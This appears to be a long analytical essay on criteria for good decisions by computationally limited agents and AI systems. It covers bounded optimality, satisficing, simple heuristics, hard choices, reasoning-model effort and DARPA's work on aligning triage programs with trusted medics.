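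A designer can settle for a program that is provably close to the best. Suppose a learning algorithm produces procedures whose quality is within 0.02 of the best possible for their running times, and estimates each procedure's quality to within 0.01. Russell and Subramanian proved that, with high probability, the resulting program is within 0.02 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.04 of the boundedly optimal one. The guarantee is useful, but it covers only programs that run a sequence of procedures and pick the best result.

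Another reply comes from resource-rational analysis, an approach to the study of the mind that Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) summarises its main idea, which is to treat limits on thinking as part of the optimisation problem and not as departures from rationality. Researchers can then study how well an agent spends its effort without first identifying the best program. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) gives a one-step version of the calculation:

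mVOC(s) = E[V(s′) − V(s) | s] − κ.

Here s is the agent's current state of deliberation, s′ is its state after one more unit of thought, V is the value of a state, and κ is the penalty for that unit. The agent should continue deliberating if the result, the marginal value of computation, is positive.

People seem to ration their thinking in something like this way. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* used a chess engine and a large collection of online games to compare how long players thought with how much they stood to gain by thinking. Players' move times reflected both the benefit of thinking longer and the disadvantage of having less time left on the clock. This is good evidence that an agent can ration its thinking sensibly without solving the whole design problem, though it does not show that the players did so optimally.

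Looking only one step ahead can also go badly wrong. In the bet on whether a number is prime, the default answer is "not prime", and dividing by 2 cannot change it. If 2 divides the number evenly, the number is not prime, and if it doesn't, the number is still probably not prime. The one-step formula therefore assigns the division no benefit, so an agent following it would never start the test, even if its computer could finish almost instantly and the agent would earn an extra 75 dollars a bet. Looking further ahead fixes this but takes more computation, which was also the problem with Good's type II rationality.

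### What the designer has to supply

Even someone who could search all 2 to the power of 67,108,864 programs would need to know what to search for. Russell and Subramanian describe the utility function as "external to the agent and its environment", and the theory also takes the set of environments and their probabilities as inputs.

Their mail sorter shows how much depends on these inputs. A letter in the right bin counts as 1 and a letter in the wrong bin as 0, but the machine can also reject a letter immediately so that someone can sort it by hand. If the post office counts a rejected letter as 0.1, the machine should run the medium procedure of the three above and reject the letter if time runs out. That plan is worth 0.30, and the same plan with the slow procedure is worth 0.28. If a rejected letter counts as 0.3, the slow procedure is better, by 0.42 to 0.40. The best program changes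 at 0.2, and the post office can't work out from the machine whether a rejected letter should count as more or less than that. The answer depends on what it costs to sort mail by hand and how much people mind when their letters go astray.

The choice of environments matters in the same way. The best triage program for last summer's patients may not be the best for a winter with a flu epidemic, so somebody has to decide how much weight each season gets.

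Defenders can fairly answer that every standard based on results needs a scoring rule and some view of which cases will come up, and that bounded optimality at least requires the designer to state them. The designer of the general-purpose program also doesn't have to specify the pattern of deadlines. But Russell and Subramanian's proof applies only to scoring rules that rank the possible actions in the same order and differ in how they treat time. Whoever sets the rule must still decide whether a patient's wait is 10 or 50 times as bad as an unnecessary bed.

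### Learning to bet on pi

An agent with limited computing power also has trouble assigning probabilities. Probability theory requires logically equivalent statements to have the same probability, but recognising that two statements are equivalent takes computation. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) concludes that one cannot expect such an agent's estimates to obey the usual laws of probability.

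Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) proposed a standard for agents with limited computing power in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*. In their version of Savage's bet on pi, an agent chooses between a guaranteed payoff of 0.6 and a payoff equal to the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1. If nobody can predict the digit better than chance, the sensible choice is the guaranteed 0.6.

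Their standard applies to an agent that faces an endless series of choices. Each time, the agent picks an option and estimates the reward it will get. A set of hypotheses, which are simple programs, does the same: each recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is rational in this sense if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it receives.
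- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it by taking its advice, and on those tests its total reward falls further and further behind its promises.

Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a new remote digit of pi and an amount x that varies. One hypothesis always recommends x and promises exactly x. Because the promise is always met, the agent cannot keep rejecting this hypothesis, and its estimates must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises slightly less than 0.5. Unpredictable digits pay 0.5 on average, so this hypothesis does better than it promises, and the agent's estimates must also reach 0.5. The agent therefore estimates at least the larger of x and 0.5. Since it may not overestimate, it has to earn that much, which requires taking the digit when x is below 0.5 and x when it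 is above. The agent learns to do this without calculating the digits of pi.

Oesterheld and colleagues also show how to build such an agent using an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The highest bidder makes the choice, pays its bid and receives the reward, so hypotheses that promise too much run out of money. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance so it can bid again later. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses themselves. A general recipe like this is a clear advantage over bounded optimality.

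The disadvantage is that the standard describes only what happens in the limit, so an agent could bet foolishly a million times and still meet it. *ARCHES* found a similar gap in logical induction, the earlier theory of mathematical uncertainty that partly inspired this one. Logical induction gives no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs. The standard also requires tests, which would be a problem in a hospital, where testing a hypothesis would mean sending real patients wherever an overconfident rule recommends. A flood-evacuation program that runs once in twenty years would never collect enough experience for the standard to be meaningful.

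### How long a reasoning model should think

Reasoning models are AI models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Their providers charge for each token, a word or part of a word, so Good's question of when to stop thinking now affects how much users pay. Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, calculated that the intermediate steps accounted for a median of 94.7% of the cost of running reasoning models on a range of benchmarks.

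Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) studied that question directly in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*. At any point in a model's reasoning, they compare the probability that its answer would be right if it stopped now with the probability that its final answer will be right if it continues. The value of continuing is the second minus the first, minus a penalty for the extra computation. The decision therefore depends on both probabilities. Suppose two attempts each have a 50% chance of ending with the right answer, but the current answer is 75% likely to be right in one and 25% likely in the other. The model should stop the first and continue the second.

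To measure how often further reasoning leads a model to abandon a correct answer, Zhou and colleagues found 379 points at which a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, already had the right answer to a mathematics problem. They restarted its reasoning four times from each point. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, with most of the losses coming from a few problems. At 348 of the points, the model kept the right answer all four times. In a separate test on held-out attempts, stopping each one at the best possible moment would have raised accuracy only from 77.3% to 79.1%, but would have used 39% fewer tokens. Choosing that moment requires already knowing the answers, and none of the practical stopping rules they tried improved accuracy while using fewer tokens.

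Other researchers have reported that accuracy falls when models think for too long. Zhou and colleagues trace much of this to a statistical illusion. Suppose three of four attempts have the right answer, and two of those three finish. Accuracy among the attempts still running drops from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed. This may not explain every result. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested each problem at each length, adding the word "Wait" whenever a model tried to stop early. Accuracy peaked at about 1,500 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones. Forcing a model to continue after it is ready to answer may do more harm than letting it decide when to stop.

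In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight models larger than the small ones Zhou and colleagues used. Users can choose how much effort each of these models puts in, and the eight included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the most expensive setting cost up to 42 times as much as the cheapest. More effort usually solved more tasks overall, but not always. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to extra-high effort on 89 computing tasks, it solved five new ones but failed eight that it had solved before. Each task ran only once per setting, so chance may explain such reversals.

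Sun and colleagues tested a simple policy that starts with the lowest effort and switches to the highest only if the answer fails a check. On every model and benchmark, this solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest effort, and for most of the commercial models it cost less. Like the mail sorter's sequences, the policy runs a quick procedure before a slow one. Part of the gain, though, must come from having a second attempt.

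The policy's savings depend on what the user's time is worth. For one model, GPT-5.6 Terra, it reduced the provider's bill by 4.8%. When Sun and colleagues also counted the user's waiting time, at the average American wage of $33.54 an hour, the saving was 19.5%.

The policy also needs a reliable way to check answers. Software often comes with tests that a program must pass, but a triage program's mistake may not become apparent until a patient in the waiting room deteriorates. The policy also accepts the first answer that passes, even if more effort would have produced a better one. This is a form of what the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing.

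## Good enough for the setting

Under satisficing, a decision is good if it meets a threshold of acceptability, even if a better option was available. This standard doesn't require comparing the decision with a best alternative, as measuring regret or looking for a machine's best program does.

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon explained the idea with the sale of a house. Offers come one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The seller starts with an aspiration level, say $15,000, and takes the first offer that reaches it. The level falls if weeks go by without such an offer and rises if good offers come easily. In other problems the chooser can also widen the search to options they had not considered. Simon calls choosers more persistent if they rely more on widening the search than on lowering the level.

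Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 both reach the level, but any sensible seller prefers $25,000. Simon's main answer to this objection is that the seller doesn't have both offers in hand. If both arrive together, the seller takes the higher one.

Accepting a good enough option can save a great deal of effort. Simon tried a similar method on two chess positions, looking for a clearly good move instead of the best one. Eight moves by each player can unfold in about 10²⁴ legal ways, but he needed to examine fewer than 100 lines of play.

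Satisficing also helps when a choice involves several goals. Someone comparing jobs can set minimum levels for salary, climate and prestige, and take the first job that meets them all, without working out how much salary a better climate is worth. An emergency department could likewise require that no patient with more than a 5% risk of deteriorating waits, and that nobody waits longer than four hours.

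When the standard for "good enough" is demanding, finding an option that meets it can be as hard as finding the best one. An example is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another.

In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) describes another way to satisfice, which is to find the best solution to a simplified problem. He and his colleagues once needed a rule for planning a factory's production when demand was uncertain. They assumed that all costs were quadratic, which made the best plan easy to compute. That plan was optimal for the simplified factory but at best satisfactory for the real one. Simon thought neither way of satisficing was better in general.

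### Is it just optimising with search costs?

The economist George Stigler argued in 1961 that a buyer should keep searching until the cost of looking further equals the expected gain. On this view, a sensible satisficer is an optimiser who takes the cost of searching into account. Simon had worked out a version of the same calculation in an appendix on the house sale.

Suppose the seller has three days and gets one offer a day, equally likely to be any amount from $10,000 to $20,000. On the last day the seller must take whatever is offered, which is $15,000 on average. So on the second day the seller should refuse anything lower than $15,000. With that rule, a seller who reaches the second day can expect $16,250 on average, so the seller should refuse anything lower than that on the first day. The table compares this plan with using the same minimum on the first two days.

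| Level on the first two days | Average sale price |
|---|---|
| $11,000 on both | $15,495 |
| $15,000 on both | $16,875 |
| $19,000 on both | $15,855 |
| $16,250, then $15,000 | $16,953 |

A seller who sticks to $15,000 loses only $78 by not optimising, but a level that is much too low or too high costs more than $1,000.

Simon replies to the critics that the calculation requires "virtually complete information" about future offers. A seller without that information can start with a high price, see what offers come in and adjust. A seller who tried to work out whether to gather more information first would face the same difficulty as Good's type II reasoner.

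This is a convincing defence of satisficing as a procedure but a weaker one of satisficing as a criterion, as Simon partly concedes. He says that to ask whether one procedure is more rational than another, we usually need a broader criterion that covers both. In the table that criterion is the average price, by which $15,000 is a better level than $19,000. The level can serve as the criterion only when reaching it is what matters, for instance if the seller needs exactly $15,000 to pay off a debt.

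### When simple rules win

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues took Simon's idea in a different direction, arguing that a rule is good or bad only relative to an environment. They call this view ecological rationality. In the right environment, a simple rule can be more accurate than a complex one and require less computation.

Take-the-best is a simple rule for choosing between two options. To guess which of two cities is larger, a person checks the most reliable clue first, such as whether a city has a top football team. If the cities differ on that clue, the person uses it to choose and ignores the rest. If not, the person checks the next clue. *How Good Are Simple Heuristics?* (Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1999) compared this rule with multiple regression, which weighs all the clues together, on 20 sets of real data. Regression fit the data it had learned from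 slightly better, getting 77% of comparisons right against 75% for take-the-best. On new data, take-the-best got 71% right and regression 68%.

Suppose, for example, that one airline's flights leave late 10% of the time, but the traveller has records of only ten of them. A simple rule ignores those ten and assumes 6%, the figure for all airlines together. Its estimate is always 4 percentage points too low, and this constant error is its bias. A more complex rule uses the airline's own record. Its estimate is right on average, but ten flights might easily include no late ones, or three, so the estimate changes from sample to sample, and the amount it changes is its variance.

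The average squared error is the bias squared plus the variance. In squared percentage points, it is 16 for the simple rule and 90 for the complex rule. The complex rule also leads to worse bookings. At a 10% risk, the cheap flight is worth 30 dollars on average, but a traveller who trusts the ten records will decline it whenever two or more of them show a late flight, which happens 26% of the time.

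The result reverses once the traveller has 57 flights on record, because the airline's own figure then has the smaller error. It could also reverse for a different airline. If that airline's flights leave late 30% of the time, the simple rule's squared error is 576, compared with 210 for the complex rule, and the simple rule still recommends a flight that loses 70 dollars on average. Ignoring the details works when airlines are similar and records are short.

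Investors face the same trade-off with more at stake. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) used seven sets of market data to compare 14 methods of choosing an optimal portfolio with dividing the money equally among the available assets. Each month, the optimising methods estimated every asset's prospects from the previous five or ten years of data and chose a new portfolio. None of the 14 was consistently better than equal division.

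The main measure was the Sharpe ratio, the average return above that of a safe investment divided by how much returns fluctuate. On data for sectors of the American stock market, the standard optimising method would have had a monthly ratio of 0.38 if it had been given the whole record in advance, against 0.19 for equal division. Using only past data, its ratio was 0.08. With 25 assets, the method has to estimate 25 average returns, 25 variances and 300 covariances. DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that it would need about 3,000 months of data, or 250 years, to beat equal division.

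Kritzman, Page and Turkington replied in *In Defense of Optimization* (2010) that the optimised portfolios had done poorly because returns were estimated from such short windows. With longer records, or even crude but plausible guesses, optimised portfolios usually did better than equally weighted ones. This limits what the original test showed, but it also fits the bias-variance explanation, because a fixed guess has no variance.

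Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) raised a deeper objection in *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference under Extreme Priors*. They proved that take-the-best and a similar rule are equivalent to Bayesian inference with infinitely strong prior assumptions. In all their simulations, a method somewhere between the simple rule and ordinary regression did better than either. A compromise also does better for the airline with a 10% risk. An estimate that gives 15% of the weight to its ten flights and 85% to the general figure has a squared error of about 14, compared with 16 for the general figure alone and 90 for the ten flights alone. So ignoring information is rarely the best option. But the traveller has to know roughly how much airlines differ to choose the 15%, and someone who doesn't know may still do well with the simple rule.

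### Choices with no best option

The cases so far have had a best option, even if nobody could find it. In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) argues that sometimes there isn't one. Two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such options "on a par".

The argument for this relies on small improvements. *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* (Kozlovski, 2023) describes someone choosing between a secure job as an accountant and a more satisfying life as a musician. Neither seems better. If the two were exactly equal, an extra $500 a year for the accountant would make accounting the better choice. For most people it wouldn't, so the jobs are not equal.

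One job may be better even if the chooser can't tell. Chang responds to this possibility with an example that Goodman (2021) retells in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*. A diner has tasted both apple pie and lemon sorbet and cares only about which tastes better to them, so there is nothing left to find out. Whipped cream improves the pie but still doesn't make it better than the sorbet. The example is less decisive than it looks, because people may be able to compare very different pleasures only roughly, and a small improvement could be too slight to show in such a comparison. Still, only a minority of philosophers think that ignorance explains why all such choices are hard.

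The dispute matters because it affects what the chooser may do next. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang accepts a coin flip when people are uncertain, or when their options can't be compared at all. A traveller who can say only that the chance of a late departure is between 10% and 25% may toss a coin. But if missing half of a sister's wedding and losing 500 dollars are on a par, Chang holds that a coin flip does not settle the choice, because it doesn't commit the traveller to either option. In hard choices, she argues, committing to an option gives people a new reason for choosing it. Cheng, in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, reports Chang's example from a 2025 talk. A person who commits to Harry makes him the best one to spend a life with, while someone who drifts into the relationship leaves him on a par with Tom and Dick.

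Chang wants AI systems to recognise hard choices, stop, and wait for a person to decide. In an interview with Cherwell (*Ruth Chang*, 2026), she said this would be expensive but that alignment, the effort to make AI act on human values, depends on it.

Goodman argues that machine-learning programs cannot represent parity. They train on an objective function, which reduces everything good and bad about a result to one number, and one number is always larger than, smaller than or equal to another. Watching what people choose doesn't help much, since someone who picks the pie may think it better than the sorbet, equal to it or on a par with it. They may not even have had a preference until they chose.

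Goodman's main example is fairness in hiring. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 60 of the men and 30 of the women are suitable. A program that recommends exactly the suitable applicants treats suitable men and women alike, but it recommends twice as many men. If it must recommend 45 of each, it has to leave out at least 15 suitable men and include at least 15 unsuitable women. Goodman considers such measures of fairness to be on a par and concludes that only people can commit to one. Someone does have to choose between them, but it doesn't follow that they are on a par, because one might be better for a particular job.

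Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, agrees that ordinary optimisers can't recognise hard choices, but suggests that a machine might do so using several scoring models that weigh the goals slightly differently. The machine would prefer an option if every model scored it highest, and would otherwise identify the choice as hard.

Suppose the accountant's job scores 8 for security and 3 for satisfaction, and the musician's scores 3 and 8. A model that gives security 55% of the weight ranks the accountant's job higher, by 5.75 to 5.25, and a model that gives it 45% ranks the musician's higher by the same margin. If a raise lifts the accountant's security score to 8.5, the models still rank the jobs differently, but if it lifts the score to 10, both rank the accountant's job higher. The machine therefore behaves as Chang says people do, in that a large improvement settles the choice but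 a small one does not.

Wang offers this as a concept and has not built it. But it weakens Goodman's claim that machines cannot represent hard choices, because several numbers, unlike a single one, can conflict. Goodman's claim that machines should not resolve such choices is a separate matter. Wang thinks a machine that recognises a hard choice could ask a person, pick at random, or revise its own goals as people do. No existing system can revise its goals nearly as much as people can, and building one that could might be dangerous.

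Asking a person isn't always possible either. A self-driving car that handed over every hard choice would be useless and unsafe. Wang also sees nothing wrong with flipping a coin between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona. Chang's case seems strongest when people are shaping their own lives, which is also Kozlovski's concern. It is harder to apply to a triage nurse, whose commitments would affect other people. Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, arguing that people should sometimes welcome the responsibility gaps that autonomous machines create.

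### Where the level comes from

Critics of satisficing also complain that the aspiration level is arbitrary. Simon replies that experience corrects a bad level, since the level falls when no option meets it and rises when every option does. He adds that there may be a natural level, such as the price at which the seller would be just as happy to keep the house.

These replies work for a seller, who bears the consequences. Suppose instead that an emergency department has eight beds and 12 patients whose risk is above the 5% limit. No arrangement is good enough. The staff can look for more beds, or they can raise the limit until four of the patients are allowed to wait. If the program adjusts the limit by itself to whatever the department can achieve, it will treat dangerous waits as acceptable during a crowded winter, so somebody has to decide whether the limit may change.

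Somebody also has to choose the 5%. Choosing it means treating a deteriorating patient's wait as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary bed, and the theory of satisficing does not provide that number. Similarly, somebody has to decide how far apart the weights in Wang's two models should be. If the models gave security 49% and 51% of the weight, the raise that lifted the accountant's score to 8.5 would make them agree, and the choice would no longer count as hard.

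Simon came across the problem in Milwaukee in the 1930s, where the school board and the public works department ran the city's playgrounds together. Their heads seemed to agree on what the playgrounds were for, but they kept arguing over how to divide spending between maintenance and supervising play. One saw a playground as a patch of green in a grey city, while the other saw it as a place where children could play with adults to help them. Nobody could measure how much either kind of spending achieved, so each judged the budget by a narrower goal from their own work. Simon added that self-interest and the desire for power can also influence which goals people choose. An engineer, a department manager and a patient in the waiting room might disagree about the 5% for much the same reasons.

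## Agreement with trusted practitioners

Under a fourth standard, where nobody can verify the right answer, a machine's decision is good if a trusted practitioner would make the same one or would be willing to leave it to the machine. An engineer, a manager and a patient who cannot agree on the 5% may still agree on which nurse they want at the triage desk, and the standard relies on that shared trust.

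This standard is attractive mainly because nobody has to write down a scoring rule. An experienced nurse may have no idea whether leaving a deteriorating patient to wait is 19 or 50 times as bad as giving a bed to someone who doesn't need it. But the nurse makes that trade-off on every shift, and a program can learn it from the nurse's choices. The standard also suits decisions whose results teach people little, such as which of two casualties to treat first, because the medic never finds out what would have happened in the other order.

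### The In the Moment programme

DARPA, the American military's research agency, has made the most sustained attempt to turn this idea into a method. Its *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) announced a programme called In the Moment and explained the approach using medical scans. Radiologists draw the edge of an organ in slightly different places, and often nobody can say where the true edge is. Researchers therefore compare an algorithm's line with the experts' lines, and call the algorithm comparable to a human if its line falls within their spread. DARPA wanted to apply the same test to decisions about which casualties to treat first.

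DARPA's call for proposals, *In the Moment*, describes two possible uses. Soldiers with little medical training could carry a program modelled on a few highly experienced medics, or a field hospital could tune a program to its commander, who would probably be held responsible for its decisions. In both cases the program would act without a person approving each decision.

The first step is to describe practitioners by their attributes, meaning stable tendencies that show in their choices. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, list four that the programme tested:

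- how far someone favours patients who are not to blame for what happened
- how far they favour members of their own unit
- how much weight they give their own safety
- whether they go looking for more casualties or stay with the ones they have

To measure an attribute, researchers give the practitioner a series of short scenarios with a fixed set of answers. One of them presents two casualties and five courses of action, and the choice indicates how much the medic cares about saving as many people as possible. People are not perfectly consistent, so Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, turn the answers into a probability distribution for each attribute instead of a single number. They put the program through the same scenarios and compare the two distributions using the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

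JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q),

where P and Q are the two distributions, M is their average and H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a distribution is. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all.

In a simplified version with only two answers, suppose a medic chooses to save more people in 8 scenarios out of 10. A program that does so in 7 out of 10 has a divergence of about 0.01 from the medic, so it is much better aligned than a program that does so in 2 out of 10, which has a divergence of about 0.28. But a program can match the medic's distribution without making the same decisions. If it also saves more people in 8 scenarios out of 10, its divergence is zero, but its two exceptions may both differ from the medic's, and then the two disagree on four scenarios. DARPA's call for proposals addresses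 this by requiring a program to show the same attributes in the same contexts.

The second step is to make a program behave according to a profile. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by Kitware, one of the contractors, describes a system in which a language model rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute, and a simple formula picks the option closest to the target. Suppose the model rates treating an injured bystander at 0.8 for favouring the blameless, and treating the injured attacker at 0.1. With a target of 0.9 the formula picks the bystander, and with 0.2 the attacker. *ALIGN* (2025) demonstrates the effect with a simpler method that puts the target into the model's instructions. With a high target for "moral desert", the model changed its decision and gave a person who had tried to stop a thief priority over the thief.

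The last step is to find out whether practitioners would hand decisions over. Error rates, the usual reason to trust a machine, mean little where no answer counts as an error, so *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision. In the planned test, triage professionals read decisions made by a program aligned to a human profile, a baseline program without one and an experienced person, then say which they would delegate to, without knowing which is which. DARPA's target was for them to prefer the aligned program to the baseline 60% of the time in the first phase and 85% in the second. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) instead presents these figures as the proportion of human decisions delegated to AI, which would be much harder to achieve.

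### What the trials found

Cohn and colleagues report an early trial with 32 military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics, in which alignment did not significantly predict trust. They suggested that about 12 questions per attribute were too few, since their preliminary analysis had called for 30 to 50. For the next trial, they gave participants a standard estimate of how badly each casualty was hurt and showed them the options the program had rejected. Alignment on saving the most lives predicted both trust and delegation in this trial. Alignment on the patients' later quality of life predicted them only after the researchers replaced their scoring method and analysed the same data again. Because the researchers chose the new method after seeing the old one fail, that result needs confirming on new participants.

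McVay and colleagues have the strongest results for battlefield triage. They recruited 75 American military personnel, 52 of them combat medics, and report results for 64. The correlation between alignment and trust was 0.22 when the program matched a participant on one attribute and 0.23 when it matched on several. When participants had to choose between the aligned program and the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time. Each one-unit rise in the alignment score multiplied the odds of that preference by 2.75.

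A correlation of 0.23 means alignment accounts for only about 5% of the variation in trust. This is compatible with the 85%, because a forced choice counts a slight preference the same as a strong one. Someone who gives one program 3.2 out of 5 for trust and the other 3.1 will pick the first. They might prefer to make the decision themselves, but the forced choice doesn't offer that option. The trial met DARPA's target and is decent evidence that medics notice when a program shares their priorities, but it is much weaker evidence that they would let it work alone.

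*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports a more awkward result from a pilot for the same programme, which gave triage scenarios to 263 civilians with no medical training. When a synthetic decision-maker made the same choice as the participant, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high. The correlations between agreement and trust were 0.15 for participants from Reddit and 0.22 for those from a paid survey site, not far from the medics' figures. These participants knew nothing about triage, so their agreement with the machine can't have been evidence that it decided well. People seem to trust whoever decides as they do. If so, willingness to delegate supports the standard only when there is a separate reason to trust the person delegating.

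Answers to written questions also might not predict what a medic does under pressure. McVay and colleagues tested this in virtual reality and found that the attribute scores predicted the order in which medics treated casualties and whom they evacuated. British researchers have since used the programme's methods. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes trials in October 2025 at Colchester and Brize Norton, where participants learned only afterwards that the "medic" they were assessing was an AI. The March 2026 announcement gives no results.

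DARPA originally planned to spend the second phase on mass-casualty events. According to Kitware, the phase began in April 2025 and also extends the work to cybersecurity, where operators have to balance keeping data secret, keeping it accurate and keeping systems running. An operator who suspects a break-in at a hospital might shut down the records system to protect patients' data, or leave it on so that doctors can work. In January 2026 Kitware described software agents that defend simulated networks, and a method for predicting which attributes matter in a given decision. It reported no trial of whether security staff would delegate to the agents. The phase was due to last 18 months and should have ended around October 2026, but the published delegation results all concern triage.

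### When the practitioner's preference is wrong

The programme measures some attributes that a medic arguably shouldn't act on. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order in which the wounded are treated. A medic who puts members of their own unit first breaks that rule when other casualties need treatment more urgently, and a program that copies the medic faithfully will break it too. Cohn and colleagues raise a similar concern, that a program aligned to someone who cares strongly about quality of life might put severely disabled patients last.

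They reply that a program should follow individual preferences only within limits set by medical doctrine and ethics. This is sensible, but it gives up part of the standard, because agreement with the practitioner then makes a decision good only among options that doctrine and ethics already allow. The attributes still help in deciding between two casualties whom doctrine treats alike.

Choosing the practitioner raises the same difficulty. DARPA expected a reference pool of three to five people whom the military already trusts, and its first-phase target was the largest cluster of attributes within the human group. Whoever chooses the pool largely determines what the program will do, because replacing one member in a pool of five can change which cluster is the largest.

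### Grading language models against professionals

Language models answer open questions, so a test can't just count how often they pick the expert's option. One solution is to ask professionals in advance what a good answer would contain. OpenAI took this approach in *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei, Hicks and colleagues, 2025), a test built from 5,000 conversations about health. It recruited 262 physicians, who had between them practised in 60 countries, to write 48,562 criteria for judging the responses. Each criterion adds or subtracts a set number of points.

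Suppose someone describes chest pain. A physician might give a response 10 points for telling them to call an ambulance, 6 for explaining what to do until it comes, and −4 for obscuring the advice with jargon. A response that recommends the ambulance but is full of jargon and doesn't explain what to do in the meantime earns 6 of a possible 16 points, or 38%. The best model at the test's release in May 2025, OpenAI's o3, scored 60% overall and 32% on a subset of 1,000 hard conversations. GPT-5 scored 46% on that subset in August 2025.

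Another model, GPT-4.1, decides whether each response meets the criteria. To check its verdicts, OpenAI compared them with physicians' verdicts on a smaller set of criteria. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians better than the average physician did on five of seven themes. This shows that the model is about as reliable as a typical physician at applying the criteria, but not that the physicians who wrote the criteria chose the right ones.

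The second solution is to let professionals compare finished work without knowing who produced it. In *GDPval*, also from OpenAI, Patwardhan, Dias, Proehl and colleagues (2025) collected 1,320 tasks, such as drafting a legal brief or an engineering plan, from professionals in 44 occupations who had 14 years of experience on average. For 220 tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's and chose the better one or called a tie. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time.

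Two professionals who graded the same pair reached the same verdict 71% of the time. An automatic grader agreed with the professionals 66% of the time. Any single verdict is therefore unreliable, but an average over hundreds of comparisons is much more stable.

Scores have risen quickly since. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. As models pull ahead of the professionals, comparing them with professionals becomes less useful for identifying the best model. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs a version called GDPval-AA, in which an AI judge compares the work of different models in pairs. This can rank the models but doesn't compare them with people.

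These tests apply the standard more loosely than In the Moment does. The model doesn't have to answer as a particular professional would. It can win with work that no professional would have thought of, as long as the professionals recognise that the work is good.

### If the experts disagree

Agreement with experts is a vague target if the experts disagree. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton, Carney and colleagues (2015) asked 115 American pathologists to diagnose 60 breast biopsies each. A panel of three specialists had already agreed on a reference diagnosis for every case.

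| Reference diagnosis | Pathologists who gave the same diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 96% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells confined to a duct) | 84% |
| Atypia (abnormal cells that raise the risk of cancer) | 48% |
| Benign, without atypia | 87% |

Overall, the pathologists matched the panel's diagnosis 75% of the time. The panel's three specialists independently gave the same diagnosis in only 75% of cases and had to discuss the rest. A program that agreed with one experienced pathologist about atypia could easily disagree with another.

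DARPA replies that disagreement among practitioners is information that a program should reproduce instead of averaging away. One hospital could tune a program to its own chief surgeon, and another could tune the same program to someone else. Kohane (2024) also starts from the view that triage has no single gold standard, and proposes an index of how effectively a model can be aligned to the preferences its users choose.

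This reply works when the experts disagree about values. Two medics may agree on every casualty's chance of survival but disagree about whether to treat one critical patient or three moderate ones, and neither need be mistaken. The reply works less well for the biopsies. When half the pathologists see atypia and half don't, a program can give either answer and still fall within the spread of expert opinion. But the patient's risk of cancer doesn't depend on who looked at the slide, so at least some of the pathologists have misjudged it. The standard is most permissive when pathologists disagree most, which is when an independent check would be most useful.

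Many real disagreements are about both facts and priorities. Cohn and colleagues dealt with this by giving every participant the same estimate of injury severity, so the remaining differences were more likely to reflect priorities. An emergency department could similarly give its nurses the same risk estimate for each patient and record only whom they send to a bed.

### If the labels are wrong

Even when experts agree, they may be wrong, and a program that learns from their labels will learn their mistakes. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) describes how managers at a large American hospital evaluated five medical AI tools. All five had high accuracy scores against labels from qualified experts, but none met expectations when the managers tried them in practice.

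The managers looked for the reason and began to question the labels. A label records an expert's conclusion, which the researchers call "know-what". In uncertain cases experts also rely on "know-how", the practices they use to reach and check a conclusion. A radiologist who is unsure about a shadow on a scan might look up an older scan or phone the doctor who ordered the new one. A tool trained on scans and labels gets none of this know-how. It can match the labels very closely and still reproduce conclusions that a careful radiologist would have treated as provisional.

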